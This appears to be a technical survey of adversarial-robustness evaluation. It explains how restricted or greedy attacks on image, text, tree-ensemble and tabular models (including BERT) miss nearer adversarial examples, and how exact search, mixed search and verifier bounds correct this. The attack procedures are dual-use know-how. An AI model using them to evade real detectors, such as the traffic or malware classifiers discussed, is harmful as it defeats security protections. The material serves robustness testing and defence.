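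1. Calculate how fast each output of the network changes as each pixel gets brighter.
2. For every pair of pixels, add up the two slopes for the target class (α) and the slopes for all the other classes (β).
3. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest −αβ.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness, remove them from the search and start again.

The attack stops when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels or when the network outputs the target class. It uses pairs of pixels because one pixel can make up for a small slope in the wrong direction in the other. For example, a pixel with slopes of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes fails the test in step 3, and so does a pixel with slopes of −0.5 and −6. Their slopes add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes.

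Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 digits with nine targets each. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 32 pixels when it did. They describe it as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking", meaning a pixel stays changed even if the change later turns out to be unnecessary.

Suppose the correct class's lead has to fall by 5. Changing pixel P lowers it by 3. Changing Q or R alone lowers it by only 1, but changing both lowers it by 10, so the smallest set that works is Q and R. Because the attack adds up separate slopes, it misses the joint effect of Q and R and starts with P and either Q or R. That lowers the lead by only 4, so the attack has to add a second pair and ends up changing four pixels instead of two.

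The attack can also only brighten pixels. A version that only darkened them succeeded 64.7% of the time. Neither version can find an example that requires brightening some pixels and darkening others.

### Fixing pixels one at a time

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, work in the opposite direction. Their l0 attack starts with every pixel free:

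1. Run an l2 attack that may change only the free pixels.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed to the error by multiplying its change by the slope at the adversarial example.
3. Fix the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
4. Repeat from the last adversarial example until the l2 attack fails.

Each round is a restricted search with one more pixel fixed than the round before. Choosing the pixel to fix by its contribution works better than choosing it by the size of its change alone, which gave l0 distances 1.5 times as large.

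Carlini and Wagner call the final set "minimal (but possibly not minimum)" because a smaller set may exist, as it does for the three-feature ensemble from earlier. The ensemble's class flips if A changes, or if B and C both change by smaller amounts. The nearest adversarial example under l2 changes B and C. Since A hasn't changed, its contribution is zero and the procedure fixes it first. B and C are then both necessary, so the procedure returns two features, although changing A alone would have been enough. An l2 search favors several small changes over one large one, which determines which features remain in the set.

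The result may not be minimal, because the attack stops the first time the l2 search fails, without checking whether it could have fixed a different pixel. The l2 search is also a heuristic, so it may fail even when an adversarial example exists.

Even so, removing pixels worked much better than adding them. On digits, with a randomly chosen target class, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 56. Relying on the saliency-map attack would have overstated the network's l0 robustness by a factor of about 3. On small colour images, the averages were 13 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 58 and 110 for the saliency-map versions. The saliency-map attack couldn't run on large photographs because each step would have involved tens of billions of pairs.

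### Sparse attacks that can change their minds

Later attacks try to avoid being stuck with an early choice. The attack in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) first tests changing each pixel on its own to each of the eight most extreme colours. It ranks these changes by their effect, then tries random combinations from the top of the list. No combination depends on an earlier one, so a bad choice doesn't affect later attempts. But the attack never uses changes ranked below the cut-off, and it may miss pixels like Q and R because they do little on their own.

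*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) keeps every feature available throughout the attack. It replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation, so that it can follow gradients towards fewer changes. A change of size z counts as z²/(z² + 0.001), so a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. After each step, the attack resets all changes below a threshold to zero, but the features it resets can change again in later steps. It raises the threshold when the current image fools the network and lowers it when the image doesn't.

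On two networks that classify digits and were trained to resist attacks, σ-zero needed to change a median of 16 pixels on one and 9 on the other. SparseFool, a 2018 attack, needed to change 469 and 463. Cinà and colleagues didn't rerun the saliency-map attack or Carlini and Wagner's attack, so σ-zero can only be compared with those indirectly. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) found in *SparseFool* that the saliency-map attack changed 2.9 times as many pixels as their own attack on a different digit network.

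How robust a network appears can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. On the second of the two digit networks, σ-zero succeeded on 98% of the images by changing at most 24 pixels, while an attack called VFGA succeeded on 5%. Testing with VFGA alone would have made the network look almost immune to changes of that size.

The most recent of these attacks, GRS, comes from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). It changes a set number of pixels, initially chosen at random, and improves the set by swapping pixels in and out:

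1. Use the slopes to draw some new pixels, favouring those that look most useful, and give each one the most damaging extreme colour.
2. Drop the same number of old pixels, favouring those that seem to contribute least.
3. Run the network on the new image and keep the swap only if it brings the image closer to an error.

The attack doesn't retry a pixel until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of other pixels. The check in the third step matters most. When the attack accepted every swap, adversarial accuracy on small colour images was 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points higher.

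In the 2026 comparison, when attacks could change up to 20 pixels, GRS reduced the adversarial accuracy of nine defended classifiers to between 3% and 12%, compared with 19% to 37% for σ-zero. By contrast, Cinà and colleagues had found that σ-zero, their own attack, did best in 17 of 18 comparisons with attacks that, like GRS, work with a set number of changes. They counted each of a pixel's three colour values as a separate feature and ran most of the attacks for 1,000 steps, whereas the 2026 comparison counted a pixel once however many of its colour values changed, and allowed 10,000 steps. Either difference could have affected the ranking.

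GRS still misses some adversarial examples. A network trained specifically against sparse attacks had an adversarial accuracy of 34.8% under GRS. Adding the results of three older attacks lowered this to 31.9%, so GRS alone had overstated the network's adversarial accuracy by at least 2.9 points.

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that adversarial training can also fail when the attack chooses pixels poorly. When they trained networks on examples from one-step l0 attacks, training sometimes collapsed through *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones.

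### Searching only smooth changes to an image

In a *query attack*, the attacker can send inputs to a model but can't see inside it. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that these attacks share. The attacker queries the model, uses the answer to generate a new perturbation, and checks whether to accept it. Some attackers see the model's confidence in each class, while others see only the final label. The main drawback is the number of queries needed.

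A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating a slope for each one takes at least that many queries per step. To save queries, an attack can search over a coarse 32 × 32 grid of colour changes and enlarge the result to cover the image. This leaves 3,072 numbers to choose, 49 times fewer. It can also build the perturbation from *low frequencies*, which are waves that vary slowly across the image.

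Such a perturbation can alter every pixel, but neighbouring pixels have to change together. The attack therefore misses examples in which neighbours move in opposite directions. In a linear model, the cost under l2 is easy to calculate. Suppose the attack has to change all four pixels in each 2 × 2 block by the same amount, and the model's weights in every block are 3, 1, 1 and −1:

- The full search can use the whole weight vector, which has a length of √(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3.46 per block.
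- The coarse search can use only the average weight, 1, on each of the four pixels, which gives a length of √4 = 2.

The coarse search therefore overstates the distance by a factor of 1.73. It would find the exact minimum if the four weights were equal, but no adversarial example at any distance if they were 1, −1, 1 and −1, because the effects would cancel out in every block. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions would give a factor of about 2, by Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, so smooth perturbations are a good choice only to the extent that the model responds to smooth patterns.

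Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) object in *GreedyPixel* that an attack which changes whole blocks searches only some of the possible pixel changes, so even unlimited queries can't guarantee the best adversarial example. This is true for blocks of a fixed size, but the objection doesn't apply if blocks can shrink to single pixels. Their own attack is also restricted, because under an l-infinity limit it moves each colour value up or down by the largest permitted amount. When they examined 1,000 examples from AutoAttack, about 30% of the changes were smaller than that.

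The norm matters here too. Perturbations built from waves usually alter the whole image, which makes them useless for measuring l0 robustness.

### Considering fewer moves in a tree ensemble

The attack on tree ensembles by Zhang and colleagues, which moves an adversarial example closer to the original input step by step, leaves every feature free. What it can find depends on the moves it considers at each step, and its designers compared three kinds:

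- Single feature: push one feature just past the edge of the region in which the current leaves apply. With d features, there are at most 2d such moves.
- All leaves: choose any other leaf in any tree, move the input to the nearest point of that leaf's box, and run the whole ensemble to see which leaves the other trees now reach.
- Leaf tuple: switch one tree to another leaf, but only if some input reaches that leaf while all the other trees keep theirs. This avoids running the whole ensemble for every move.

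A single tree can show how an attack that changes one feature at a time gets stuck. The tree outputs "yes" if A is 6 or more. If A is below 6, it outputs "yes" when B is 2 or more and "no" otherwise. The original input has A = 0 and B = 0, so the tree outputs "no". The attack has found an adversarial example at A = 6 and B = 0, which is an l2 distance of 6 from the original input.

Lowering A below 6 changes the answer back to "no", and raising B to 2 keeps the "yes" but increases the distance to 6.3. The attack rejects both moves and stops at a distance of 6, although there is an adversarial example at A = 0 and B = 2, a distance of 2. Reaching it requires changing both features at once. A leaf-tuple move can do this because it switches the tree to the leaf for "A below 6, B at least 2" and moves to the point in that leaf's box closest to the original input.

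A leaf in a deep tree usually depends on several features, so changing one is often not enough to reach it. Attacks that follow the decision boundary in small steps have a similar problem, because the path to a nearer adversarial example may first lead farther from the original input.

The table gives average l2 distances and times per input for boosted trees, using figures from 2020. The random changes in the fourth row get the attack moving again when it is stuck.

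| Search | mnist | fmnist |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.229 in 0.069 s | 0.181 in 0.061 s |
| All leaves | 0.081 in 2.37 s | 0.080 in 3.93 s |
| Leaf tuple | 0.108 in 0.105 s | 0.096 in 0.224 s |
| Leaf tuple with random changes | 0.072 in 0.243 s | 0.073 in 0.400 s |
| Exact attack | 0.043 in 32.5 s | 0.049 in 49.3 s |

On mnist, single-feature moves overstated the minimal distance by a factor of 5.3, compared with 2.5 for leaf-tuple moves. The difference was much smaller on higgs, where single-feature moves gave a distance of 0.011 and leaf-tuple moves gave 0.009.

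Adding random changes helped the leaf-tuple attack more than giving it more moves to choose from. With random changes, it found closer adversarial examples than the all-leaves search did, in about a tenth of the time. Random changes can help because the attack can still change every feature, so it can still reach the nearest adversarial example.

Leaf-tuple moves can still get stuck when two trees have to switch leaves at once, but Zhang and colleagues prove a partial guarantee. When the attack stops, any single switch that would bring the example closer to the original input lowers the ensemble's total so much that the model no longer misclassifies it. Combining several of these switches in different trees would lower the total even further. The final example is therefore the nearest adversarial example among all valid combinations of its own leaves and the leaves in those switches, though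 one that uses other leaves may be nearer.

### Trying words in a fixed order

Attacks on text often replace words with near-synonyms. If each of 20 words has five possible substitutes, there are 6²⁰ − 1 altered texts, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A *greedy search* tries every substitute for every remaining word, keeps the best one and repeats, so the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length.

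*Word-importance ranking* needs fewer queries, and their number grows only in proportion to the text's length. The attack deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with a marker for an unknown word, and records how far the model's confidence falls. It then goes through the words once, from most to least important, replacing each with its most damaging substitute until the model makes a mistake.

The ranking can go wrong in two ways. A word may be important but have no damaging substitute. Importance can also change as the text changes. In "a charming and touching film", deleting either adjective may have little effect because the other still makes the review positive, so both rank low. A bad order weakens the attack even if the attack eventually reaches every word, probably because the altered text as a whole has to stay similar to the original and early substitutions can use up the permitted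 change.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared the algorithms under identical conditions. These results are for 500 short movie reviews, with the language model BERT as the victim and substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings:

| Search algorithm | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 48.8% | 49 |
| Ranking by unknown-word marker | 53.6% | 58 |
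| Ranking that also tests the substitutes | 73.6% | 205 |
| Greedy search | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, keeping the best eight texts | 81.2% | 632 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 |

The simple ranking did only about five points better than a random order. The ranking that also tested the substitutes came within five points of greedy search, even though it too fixed the order at the start. So most of the loss came from ranking words without testing their substitutes, and much less came from fixing the order. But testing the substitutes took almost as many queries as greedy search.

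The simple ranking did unusually badly in that case. On longer restaurant and business reviews, with the same model and substitutes, it succeeded on 92.3% with 344 queries, while greedy search succeeded on 93.2% with 3,668. Yoo and colleagues recommend word-importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, is a similar attack for images. It ranks the pixels by their gradients in a surrogate model, then goes through them in that order. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour values and keeps the best. One pass over a 32 × 32 image takes 8,192 queries.

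A poor pixel order mainly wastes time if the attack may change every pixel, but if it may change only 20, the order determines which ones it changes, and the rest are in effect fixed. Under the 20-pixel limit, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured adversarial accuracies of 48% to 69% with GreedyPixel on the nine defended classifiers, and 6% to 18% with Sparse-RS, an attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps the swaps that help. The two attacks differ in other ways too, but being able to undo a choice of pixel seems to have helped more than choosing well at first.

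### When the search space and the algorithm change together

Many papers on text attacks both introduced a new search algorithm and changed the rules for acceptable substitutions. Yoo and colleagues point out that nobody could then tell whether a higher success rate came from a better algorithm or from looser rules. TextFooler, for example, was compared with an earlier genetic algorithm even though the two used different tests to filter out unsuitable texts. In a more serious case, the new method had no rule to preserve the meaning of the text, while the older method had one.

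The rules for substituting words can matter more than the search algorithm. For BERT on movie reviews, greedy search succeeded on 20.6%, 59.4% or 78.6% of the texts, depending on which of three sets of substitutes and similarity tests Yoo and colleagues used. Under the strictest set, all ten algorithms they tested succeeded on between 17.0% and 21.8%. A weak algorithm with loose rules could therefore outscore a strong one with strict rules. Under the same rules, some of the more elaborate methods lost their apparent advantage. On the longer reviews with HowNet substitutes, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 89.3% of the texts, fewer than greedy search, and used 11,015 queries, three times as many.

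## Features the attacker cannot change and features the evaluator chose not to change

An evaluator may fix a feature during an attack because no attacker could change it, or because fixing it makes the search faster. The search runs identically either way, but the result overstates robustness only if a real attacker could have changed the feature. Text attacks involve a similar distinction between the rules on which words can replace which, which are part of the threat model, and the order in which the attack tries the words, which only saves time. Removing a feature from the model itself produces a different model with its own minimal distances.

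The two-tree loan model from earlier illustrates all three practices. It rejects an applicant with 23 months of seniority and an income of 2,900. One more month of seniority would change the decision to approval, but no increase in income would.

- Suppose the bank gets seniority from the tax office but lets applicants state their own income. The threat model then bars changes to seniority, and the search varies only income. It finds nothing, which is the right answer, because no lie about income will get this applicant a loan.
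- Suppose applicants state their own seniority too, but the evaluator fixes it to save time. The search again finds nothing and the evaluator counts the applicant as robust, although one invented month would be enough.
- Suppose the bank drops seniority and retrains, and the new model consists of the income tree alone. The applicant's total is now −0.2, which is still a refusal, but an extra 100 of income wins approval.

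The search varies only income in all three cases, but removing seniority gives a different result from fixing it. When seniority is fixed at 23 months, its tree still contributes −0.5, which no income can offset. That contribution disappears when the bank removes seniority.

If A is the set of features that the attacker can change, the correct answer for an input x is the restricted distance r_A(x). Pruning branches that depend on features outside A therefore speeds up the search without introducing any error. An error can arise only when the evaluator also fixes features inside A.

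### An exact search within the attacker's limits

In Zaro's tests of traffic detectors, the threat model lets attackers change 42 of the 82 features. Under this model, attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine responds or how the network software frames the exchange. They can therefore change the packet counts, sizes and timing of the traffic they send, but not the server's responses, protocol flags or initial window sizes.

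The budget is an l-infinity distance on a logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double the value of a typical feature. A budget of 0.5 allows about a fivefold change, which Zaro treats as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

Zaro first ran two heuristic searches. One moved each feature to either end of its permitted range and kept the changes that lowered the detector's score. This can skip over a threshold in the middle of the range, so the other search tried values just below and just above the model's thresholds. Both change one feature at a time, so they can miss evasions that need several changes at once. Zaro then ran the exact attack from Kantchelian and colleagues with the same 42 features and the same budgets. The table gives the share of malicious connections that the models still detected.

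| Search | Budget | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the range | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Values around thresholds | 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Exact | 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Values around thresholds | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Exact | 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The exact results are ranges because the solver left 49 cases undecided. In those cases, it either ran out of time or returned a change that did not fool the real model. Testing about 1,000 connections in each of five repetitions, with two models and two budgets, gives about 20,000 cases. The 49 undecided cases and the 55 evasions the solver found are each roughly a quarter of a percent of that total.

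In three of the four comparisons, the search around thresholds gives a detection rate slightly below the minimum that the exact search proved. This is impossible if both searches cover the same connections under the same limits, so either the connections or the limits must have differed slightly. Zaro doesn't explain the discrepancy. It amounts to at most about three connections per repetition, so it doesn't affect the main result that a weak search cannot account for the high scores.

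Zaro had not expected the trees to resist the attack so well, and suggests that many of their comparisons use server responses and flags, which this attacker cannot change. The trees would then resemble the loan model with seniority fixed, where the part the attacker can't change determines the decision. Zaro has not tested this explanation. It could be tested by counting how many comparisons use the 40 fixed features, or by letting the attacker change those features one group at a time and rerunning the search.

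When the solver certifies a connection, it proves that the connection's 40 fixed features are enough to ensure detection, however the attacker changes the other features within the budget. This is true whatever the reason for fixing those 40.

### Attackers with more access

The certificate also covers an attacker who can change only some of these 42 features, because fixing more features never brings an adversarial example closer, but it doesn't cover one who can change any other feature. In a botnet, for example, the attacker often also runs the server that the infected machine reports to, and so may be able to shape the responses that Zaro's threat model holds fixed. If the trees rely on those responses, this attacker might evade them easily.

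The choice of 42 features is otherwise fairly generous to the attacker. Some of them, such as the number of bytes per second, depend partly on the victim's responses, and Zaro points out that excluding them could only raise the scores.

Evaluators can easily restrict an attack too much when a feature looks immutable in the database. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats repayment amounts, transaction frequencies and self-reported income as open to manipulation, and date of birth and account age as immutable. This is reasonable for an applicant who edits a form, but a fraudster who buys or steals an old account gets its age without altering any record. A robustness score that assumes a fixed account age would overstate the bank's security against that fraudster, even if the attack's search were exact.

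Threat models can also limit the direction of a change. Attackers often disguise malware by adding harmless-looking content, since deleting code might break it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a detector for Android apps that such additions cannot fool. Many detectors add up the evidence from an app's features. If one feature counts +5 towards malware and the attacker adds six harmless ones worth −1 each, the total falls to −1 and the app passes. The new detector instead keeps the largest value on each of several scales, so the 5 remains however much the attacker adds. Its final step never lowers the malware score when one of those values rises.

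None of the five families of attacks that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded it. They note that removing or obfuscating features is also feasible, but leave this outside their threat model. An attacker who disguises the feature worth 5 lowers the maximum to the highest remaining value, and the guarantee does not cover this case.

Some attackers don't start from a known attack. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data at a time, average detection of the missing family was 76.2% for the random forest and 40.2% for XGBoost. Both models had detected 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest heuristic search at budgets up to 0.2. That robustness score was accurate for known attacks under that search, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict how the detectors would handle new kinds of attack.

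### Changes that have to fit together

A list of free features may still allow impossible inputs, because features depend on one another. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such identities. All eight held for every original connection, but 74% to 93% of the altered connections broke an identity that involved a changed feature.

Zaro therefore reran most of the heuristic attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. Under the search that tries only the ends of each range, at a budget of 0.5, detection went from 99.8% to 99.7% for the random forest and from 99.3% to 99.4% for XGBoost. Neither change was significant. The exact search enforced whole numbers and the order of minimum, mean and maximum, but apparently not these identities. Its certificates still hold for real traffic because they cover the possible connections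 as well as some impossible ones. But some of the 55 evasions may be connections that no attacker could produce.

Attacks designed for images can produce invalid records when applied to tabular data. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that one such attack, HopSkipJump, did so unless an extra step enforced the rules of the data, which added little to the running time. Evaluators add constraints like these to keep the examples valid, whereas they restrict the search to a subset of features to save time.

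The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) warns that restricting which features can change shrinks the search space and may weaken the attack. How much this matters depends on why the features are fixed. An attacker cannot change someone's blood type, so holding it fixed excludes no usable attack. But ruling out a change only because it is unusual removes an option the attacker could have used. The review also notes that poorly specified constraints can both admit invalid examples and rule out too many valid ones.

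Attacks on loan models could be better constrained. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) limits its attacks to features that a borrower could change, but describes them as "stylised approximations of manipulation". It calls for attacks that keep whole-number features whole, change one-way features only in the allowed direction, and stay within a budget for the total change.

### Sensitivity to a named set of features

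A model is *sensitive* to a set of features if changing only those features can change its decision. *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, gives the example of two loan applicants, both 25-year-old men, who spend 55,000 and 50,000. The model confidently approves one and refuses the other.

If the named features are exactly those the attacker can change, a proof that the model isn't sensitive to them is stronger than any robustness score, because it covers changes of any size to every possible input, not only those in a test set. Often no such proof is available because the model is sensitive. Ahmad and colleagues tested XGBoost models one feature at a time, counting a model as sensitive to a feature if changing it could move the predicted probability from at least 65% to at most 35%. An ordinary breast cancer model was sensitive to 4 of its 11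 features, and a version trained to resist attacks was sensitive to 2. Another model trained to resist attacks was sensitive to all 23 of its features. A model trained this way can still be sensitive because the training guards against small changes near the training data, while the sensitivity test allows large changes anywhere.

Varshney and colleagues proved that deciding whether changing a single named feature can flip the sign of a tree ensemble's total is NP-hard, even when every tree makes only one comparison. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target k. Each number gets a tree that contributes either that number or zero, depending on a yes/no feature. The named feature's tree contributes −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Changing that feature flips the sign of the total only if the other trees' contributions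 add up to exactly k, so deciding whether a flip is possible means solving the subset-sum problem.

A sensitive pair can also be too unrealistic to matter. On census data, an unconstrained search by Varshney and colleagues found that changing only a person's age from 66 to 86 flipped a prediction, but the record listed someone who had never worked as having a transport occupation and a 92-hour week. When they steered the search towards combinations found in the data, it returned a more ordinary 40-hour week and ages of 33 and 46. Even this record combined a doctorate with an education code of 13.5, when 13 means a bachelor's degree. Including unrealistic inputs in the search makes a model look more vulnerable than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by a threat model that is too narrow.

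One strange pair of inputs is little evidence of how widespread the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore count the regions of the input space where changing the named features can move the output by more than a chosen amount. A region is a set of inputs that fall on the same side of every threshold in the trees. They imagine a regulator who accepts sensitivity in at most 1% of the input space. If the method estimates 0.8%, with an error of at most a tenth of the true value at 90% confidence, then the true share is below 0.9% at that confidence, and the model passes.

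The method finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the best alternative. But it counts every region equally, so a region containing most real applicants has the same weight as one containing none.

### Removing features from the model

An attacker gains nothing by changing a feature that has been removed from the model. But the model may then rely more on the remaining features, as the loan model did on income, so removing a feature can raise or lower robustness.

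Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, used four methods to reduce the number of features in a dataset that had more than 260, and trained five kinds of classifier on the reduced data. They attacked the models by flipping 5% or 15% of the training labels, planting a hidden trigger in the training data, and adding the same number to every feature of every test input.

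Their *mitigation score* is the drop in accuracy that an attack causes before the reduction, minus the drop it causes afterwards. For a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from both, all four methods had positive scores under every attack. For a single decision tree, repeatedly discarding the least important features increased the damage from altered test inputs. For random forests, no method helped consistently.

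A positive mitigation score doesn't mean that the smaller model is more accurate under attack. If an attack cuts accuracy from 95% to 75% before the reduction and from 85% to 75% after it, the score is +10 points even though accuracy under attack is still 75%. These attacks also don't look for the nearest adversarial example. Adding the same number to every feature tests only one direction through the input space, so the experiments can't show whether minimal distances grew or shrank.

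One of the four methods, principal component analysis, replaces the original features with a smaller number of weighted mixtures rather than removing individual features. An attacker can usually influence those mixtures by changing any of the original features.

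## Recovering what a restricted search missed

The simplest fix is to run the full search on every input where the pruned search finds no adversarial example. Cascioli and colleagues tested this approach, called mixed search, in 2024. They gave the pruned search a short time limit and ran the full search, with its usual longer limit, whenever the pruned search timed out or proved that changing only the free features could not succeed.

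The mixed search finds an adversarial example whenever the full search can. If the pruned search succeeds, its example also fools the full ensemble and lies within the permitted distance. If it fails, the mixed search runs the full search with its usual time limit, so it finds whatever the full search would have found. It can do slightly better than the full search, because the pruned search may succeed on an input where the full search would have timed out.

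On average, the mixed search was about 4 times as fast as the full search, and it fell back on the full search for 10.5% of inputs. The time spent on fallbacks varied a great deal. The last column below gives it as a share of the time for a full search of all the inputs, calculated from the published run times.

| Ensemble, dataset and attack | Inputs that needed the full search | Speed-up | Share of full search time |
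|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT forest, fmnist, veritas | 2.1% | 20.5 | 2% |
| XGBoost, mnist, exact | 4.0% | 5.1 | 5% |
| Random forest, webspam, veritas | 13.9% | 1.2 | 57% |
| Random forest, vehicle, veritas | 32.8% | 1.1 | 80% |

The inputs that needed the full search took about as long as any others in the first two rows, but much longer than average in the last two. Many of the pruned searches in those last two rows had timed out, and an input that is slow to search with a few free features is likely to be even slower with all of them free. The vehicle times varied widely between repetitions, so the 80% is a rough figure.

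The time limit for the pruned search also affects the speed-up. For veritas on random forests for fmnist, the speed-up was 2.8 with a limit of 0.001 seconds, 3.2 with 0.01, 2.3 with 0.1 and 1.1 with 1 second. Too many inputs go to the full search when the limit is very short, and the pruned search wastes time on hard inputs when it is long. Cascioli and colleagues point out that tuning the limit would use up the time saved.

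### Why the distances stay too high

The mixed search gives the right adversarial accuracy at the distance searched, provided that the full search finishes, but a distant success still stops it from finding the nearest example. Let δ be the permitted distance. As before, r(x) is the minimal distance and s(x) is the minimal distance when only the free features can change. With an exact attack and no timeouts, the mixed search returns

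- s(x) if s(x) < δ;
- r(x) if r(x) < δ ≤ s(x);
- no example if r(x) ≥ δ.

Only the second case involves a repair, which is why the mixed search barely changed the average distances on most datasets.

The robustness curve has the same problem at every distance t below δ. An input with r(x) = 0.01 and s(x) = 0.05 counts as robust at 0.03, although it has an adversarial example within that distance. To get the curve right at 0.03, the evaluator has to rerun the mixed search with a permitted distance of 0.03.

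Some results from a run at one permitted distance can be reused at another. An adversarial example found at 0.02 is also valid for that input at every larger distance, and a proof that none exists within 0.05 also holds at every smaller distance. But the speed-up will probably shrink as the permitted distance falls, because fewer inputs will have an adversarial example that changes only free features, and more will need the full search.

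### Searching only below the distance already found

The evaluator can correct the distances by using the restricted result as an upper bound. If the restricted search finds an adversarial example at distance u, an exact search over all features only has to look for examples nearer than u. It either finds one or proves that u is the minimal distance.

Under l-infinity, an adversarial example nearer than the ceiling u can't change any feature by u or more. Any comparison whose threshold is at least u from the feature's original value therefore has a known result, and the evaluator can prune it from the trees. Unlike fixing features, this pruning can't exclude a nearer example.

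In the earlier three-feature ensemble, the search restricted to A found an example at 0.10, which becomes the ceiling for the full search. Below 0.10, A can't cross its threshold, so its tree is constant and the full search only has to consider B and C. It finds the example at 0.03. Below 0.03, only B can cross its threshold, which isn't enough to flip the class, so 0.03 is the minimum.

The saving could be large on real models. Suppose a mid-grey pixel has ten thresholds spread evenly between black and white. About six of them lie within 0.3 of its value, but on average fewer than one lies within 0.021, the average distance the pruned search found for XGBoost on mnist. Cascioli and colleagues did not test this repair, so the saving on their models is unknown.

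A heuristic attack can first lower the restricted search's upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The attack by Zhang and colleagues starts from adversarial examples, normally 20 random ones, and moves them towards the original input, with every feature free to change. Starting it from the example the restricted search found would take a fraction of a second, and the result could never be farther from the input than that example.

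Most of the remaining time is likely to be spent proving that no adversarial example exists. As De Palma and colleagues describe, neural network verifiers split a problem into cases and look for an adversarial example in each. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one, but it has to settle every case to prove that there are none. On a small digit network, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) made about 29,000 checks on average when it found an adversarial example that changed at most six pixels, and about 5.9 million when it proved that none existed. The second figure is about 200 times the first, though both averages cover only a few images.

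A good ceiling makes the proof easier, but the proof is still necessary. If the restricted search has already found the nearest example, the full search spends all its time confirming this. The ceiling is still useful if the evaluator stops the solver early, because the evaluator already has the restricted example. Cascioli and colleagues note that the unfinished solutions from a mixed-integer solver are of little practical use for this problem.

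### Combining an upper and a lower bound

When exact search is too slow, a verifier's lower bound and an attack's upper bound give an interval that must contain the minimal distance.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published both bounds and the exact distances for the same boosted models. Their lower bounds under l-infinity came from the 2019 verifier that ignores some of the conflicts between trees. The table gives average distances and times per input. The averages cover 500 inputs for both bounds and 50 for the exact method, except on webspam, where the exact averages also cover 500.

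| Model | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound | Time for both bounds | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 9.6 s | 375 s |
| mnist, robustly trained | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.298 | 7.8 s | 13 min |
| covtype, ordinary | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 4.2 s | 10 min |
| higgs, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 13 s | 52 min |
| webspam, ordinary | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 9.8 s | 27.5 s |

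Intervals can be useful even when they are wide. On mnist, the bounds alone show that robust training increased the average distance by a factor of between about 9 (0.255/0.029) and about 27 (0.298/0.011). The exact averages give a factor of about 20.

The width of an interval shows how much is unknown, but the exact distances are needed to tell how much of it comes from the attack and how much from the verifier. For the ordinary mnist model, most of the width came from the attack, while for covtype more of it came from the verifier. The width also depends on the norm. Under l2, the bounds for the ordinary mnist model were 0.013 and 0.072, a factor of 5.5 apart instead of 2.6.

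The verifier has to leave every feature free. If it runs on the pruned ensemble, it gives a lower bound on the restricted distance, which may be far above the minimal distance. In the three-feature ensemble with only A free, the attack and the verifier would both return 0.10, so the interval would have zero width even though the true distance is 0.03.

The bounds may leave a yes/no question undecided for some inputs. With veritas, this happens if the evaluator stops the search while the cut-off is still between the lower and upper bounds on the ensemble's output.

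Adversarial accuracy then becomes an interval, as in Zaro's tests of traffic detectors. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) tested whether changing a few pixels could fool various image classifiers. It first ran the sparse attack σ-zero on most of the networks, and skipped the verifier for any image with a known adversarial example within the pixel limit. For one digit network that classified all 100 test images correctly, this left 57 images at a limit of five pixels. The new verifier proved 52 of these safe, so adversarial accuracy is between 52% and 57%. The best earlier verifier proved only 30 safe, which would have given a range of 30% to 57%. At six pixels, the new verifier's range was 29% to 46%.

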